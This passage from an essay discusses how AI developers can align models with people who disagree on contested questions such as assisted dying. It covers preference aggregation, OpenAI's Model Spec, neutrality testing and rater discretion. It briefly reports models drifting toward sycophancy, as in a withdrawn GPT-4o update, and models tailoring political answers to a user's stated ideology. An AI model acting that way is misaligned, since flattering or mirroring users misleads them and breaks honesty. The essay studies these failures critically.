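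The case for combining preferences has a theorem behind it, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that an AI system and all the people it serves obey the usual axioms of expected utility theory and share the same factual beliefs. Suppose also that the system prefers x to y whenever everyone else does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

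Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because someone who might turn out to be any of these people should give each the same probability.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that real preferences fit such functions, and that anyone can compare preferences between people without a further moral argument. Suppose the 55 supporters value For at 1 and Against at 0, while the 45 opponents do the reverse. With equal weights, For wins 55 to 45. Doubling the opponents' values, to 2 for Against and 0 for For, wouldn't change any choice they make, but Against would then win 90 to 55, and the theorem doesn't determine which scale is right.

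Developers can set the model's conduct by principle and still collect feedback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters in RLHF usually judge something narrower than what they want for themselves, such as which answer is more harmless or follows instructions better. They call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments and conclude that RLHF already trains models toward standards, even though developers describe it as learning preferences. On disputed questions, developers could therefore ask users which answer states each side's case in a form its supporters would accept, rather than which answer they prefer. The 100 users split over which answer they prefer, but all of them could choose Both as the answer that meets this standard, including the 55 who would rather read For.

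*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that preference data is fixed when developers collect it, so a deployed model optimizes for the preferences people had then, while its users and the world change. A written standard can also go out of date, but its publisher can amend a sentence publicly.

One objection is that this approach is paternalistic, because it gives people something other than what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a good assistant still learns what each user wants, while following general standards about how to help. When a choice is hard, the assistant helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. This suits someone deciding on her own end-of-life care, but it works less well for a student preparing one side of a debate, so a workable standard needs to allow explicit requests for a one-sided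 case.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

A standard needs some justification other than popularity. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral principles.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, apply this idea to two popular targets: following the user's intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both are incomplete because they give too little guidance to systems that work in many fields and affect many parties. They also think neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's behavior to the people it affects.

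If a woman asks a model how to raise assisted dying with her sick father, following her intentions leaves out his interests. A rule to be harmless doesn't settle the answer either, because supporters and opponents of assisted dying disagree about which answer would harm him. Gabriel and Keeling propose that models follow principles that come from a fair process and can be justified to people with different values.

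Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favor negotiated standards, with a separate one for each role. A debate coach and a hospital information service could reasonably follow different rules on assisted dying. The researchers argue that people will agree more easily on such rules than on a single scale for ranking every outcome.

People may not agree on the rules either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that models could then follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This gives considerable power to whoever predicts the agreement, since a developer could easily conclude that reasonable people would agree with the developer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that each party could use its own system where the effects on others are small, but this brings back personalization.

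There is some experimental evidence that a fair procedure can reduce the influence of politics on the choice of principles for AI. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Some participants chose a principle for an AI system without knowing which position they would occupy, while others knew their position. Those who didn't know their position were more likely to choose principles that put the worst-off first, and to endorse them on reflection. Greater concern for fairness, not political orientation, explained the difference.

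This is an encouraging sign that people can agree on procedure, but that agreement may not carry over to disputes like assisted dying. People can agree to put the worst-off first and still disagree about whether the worst-off are patients who can't get help to die or patients who feel pressure to accept it.

### What developers have written down

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the rules in an earlier edition. They include assuming an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and not facilitating targeted manipulation of political views.

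OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how such rules interact with users' instructions. Hard rules, mostly about serious harm, apply whatever anyone asks. Everything else is a default. The model can adjust tone and style to hints in the conversation, but only an explicit instruction can override objectivity. OpenAI's reason is that an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. Applied to assisted dying, the defaults imply something like this:

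| What the user does | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Asks whether assisted dying should be legal | Answer objectively, covering the serious positions |
| Asks the same thing but mentions "the euthanasia lobby" | Give the same substance |
| Writes casually | Perhaps answer casually, with the same substance |
| Asks for the best case for legalization | Make that case |

This directly rejects mirroring but lets users steer the model if they choose. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through hidden instructions in its own products, such as ChatGPT. However, other companies that build on its models can set a point of view. If a campaign group does so, the people who use its chatbot may not be able to see the change.

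OpenAI continues to revise the text. Its August 18, 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). This matters for politics because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that a premise in the question shifted models' answers more than loaded wording did.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models takes a similar approach. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and not volunteer its own opinions, but the businesses that deploy it can adjust this default.

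Governments can also set a standard. In July 2025, a US executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, a description that is politically disputed.

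### Testing for neutrality

Both companies have published tests of their own models. An October 2025 press report, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, describes OpenAI's test, which checks, among other things, whether ChatGPT talks as if it had political opinions of its own, amplifies a user's emotional political language, or covers a contested topic one-sidedly. The report criticizes OpenAI for measuring these behaviors instead of defining "bias".

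The behaviors are still worth measuring, and they are easier to check than a general claim of neutrality. But a hedged answer could pass all three checks, since it expresses no opinion, inflames nobody and favors neither side. Anthropic's test instead uses pairs of prompts that ask for similar help but take opposite political sides. This would catch a model that writes a strong essay for assisted dying and a weak one against it, though two equally weak essays might pass.

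OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that test compliance with the Spec as a whole. It reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, but notes that judging older models by newer rules slightly exaggerates the improvement.

All of these results are self-reported, and independent researchers have found more to criticize. The *POW* audit found that most models argued more readily for left-liberal positions than for several others. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that answers from both companies' models shifted with the ideology stated in the user's biography. A biography isn't an explicit instruction to take a side, so these shifts seem to conflict with both companies' stated defaults, unless the models treated the biography as a request to answer in character.

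Every test of neutrality assumes a view of what neutral means, so a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model is neutral. Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that complete political neutrality is impossible and that developers can only approximate it. Even a careful two-sided answer has to choose its terms, and "assisted dying" and "assisted suicide" each suit one side better. It also has to present one case first and decide whether to include a third position. Refusing to answer avoids those choices but may help whichever side benefits from the existing law.

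OpenAI dropped the phrase "politically unbiased" from a policy document, according to the Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*, although a spokesperson said objectivity remained central. If complete neutrality is out of reach, the document is more accurate without the phrase. Developers can still remove particular biases, such as putting more effort into one side's essays, without claiming to have removed them all.

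### Who writes the principles and who applies them

A written principle still leaves open whose views count. As Halpern and colleagues argue, choosing principles is another way of aggregating preferences. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company also considers public feedback, and developers can use public-input exercises, but the company decides what to adopt.

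Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, conclude that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written constitutions all fail to give morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree. Replacing users' votes with a company's own text makes the decision easier to find but doesn't give the company the authority to make it for everyone.

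Principles also conflict. Suppose a user whose father died in pain asks whether his father was right to want help to die. Agreeing would be warmer, but mentioning the other side would be more even-handed. If the written principles don't rank warmth and even-handedness, the raters who judge the answers must decide which takes priority.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls raters' freedom in applying principles "alignment discretion" and compares raters to judges, who also have to apply abstract principles that conflict. The paper proposes ways to measure this discretion and applies them to two public datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, to show which principles raters implicitly prioritize. It concludes that current methods leave raters too much unexamined discretion, which risks "alignment-washing", where a list of attractive principles makes a model seem more ethical than it is.

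Combining several principles into one score hides the ranking further. If a developer scores answers from 0 to 10 for warmth and for accuracy, then averages the two, an answer with 10 for warmth and 2 for accuracy gets 6 and beats one with 5 for each. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object that a high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another. They recommend treating some requirements, such as safety and privacy, as fixed limits. Where legitimate disagreement remains, the system could preserve several positions, adapt to the context or refer the decision to the people it affects.

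One study tested four models on 91 artificial prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement or missing information. By its criteria, only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The study presents this as a demonstration, not an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use. It shows that an answer can look helpful and safe while ignoring a conflict between principles.

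Developers can leave less to discretion by settling conflicts between principles in advance. In its Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledges that honesty can clash with warmth and rules out white lies that amount to sycophancy. OpenAI aims for rules precise enough that two readers would usually agree on whether an answer breaks them. No list of examples will cover every conflict, and someone has to make another decision to add each new one.

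### Keeping the model to the text

Even when the text is clear, a model may not follow it. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can unintentionally teach behavior that contradicts it. Models can also learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. In the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, for example, user feedback pulled the model away from its intended behavior.

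The two-camp example shows when this pull is strongest. Suppose a developer first trains a model to follow the written standard, so that it answers Both 95% of the time, For 2.5% and Against 2.5%. The developer then trains it again on the users' comparisons, with no penalty for breaking the standard.

| Optimization strength in the later round | Both, if prompts carry no cue | Both, if 90% of users with this kind of prompt favor For |
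|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 95% | 59% |
| β = 5 | 94% | 1% |
| β = 10 | 90% | almost 0% |

The majority's small lead barely changes the model's behavior at these strengths, but a strong cue about which side the user is on quickly overrides the earlier training. A developer who tests only with neutral prompts could therefore miss almost all of the damage. To keep the model following the text, the developer would have to reward compliance during the later round too, then test the model with prompts that make the user's views obvious.

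### What publication adds

Defenders of written standards can accept much of this criticism and still prefer such standards to a reward model trained on pooled comparisons. That training also settles who wins and which values matter most, but nobody can read the decision in the model's parameters. OpenAI argues that a published rule lets people tell whether a behavior they dislike is a mistake or a policy. If a model caricatures the views of people who oppose assisted dying, they can point to the rule on objectivity and show that the model broke it. If the rule itself is unfair, they can criticize its wording.

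OpenAI also reports that its staff can often reach real consensus once they write the tradeoffs down precisely. Employees of one company are a much narrower group than the public, so this only modestly supports the idea that people can agree on conduct while disagreeing on substance. Still, the two camps have a reason to agree on a rule that requires a fair statement of both cases, because it protects whichever side turns out to be weaker. Neither can be sure that it will always be the majority among a model's users, or that the developer will always share its opinion.

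People who can criticize a rule can't necessarily change it. Schuster and Kilov compare AI systems with public health officials and car designers, who also make controversial decisions without being elected. They think people have reason to accept those decisions if democratic institutions indirectly oversee them and the decision-makers can give reasonable justifications, which lets others challenge the decisions and seek a remedy. A published standard helps the developer justify its decisions, but oversight and a remedy have to come from outside the standard, for example from a regulator or an independent body that hears complaints and can require the developer to respond.
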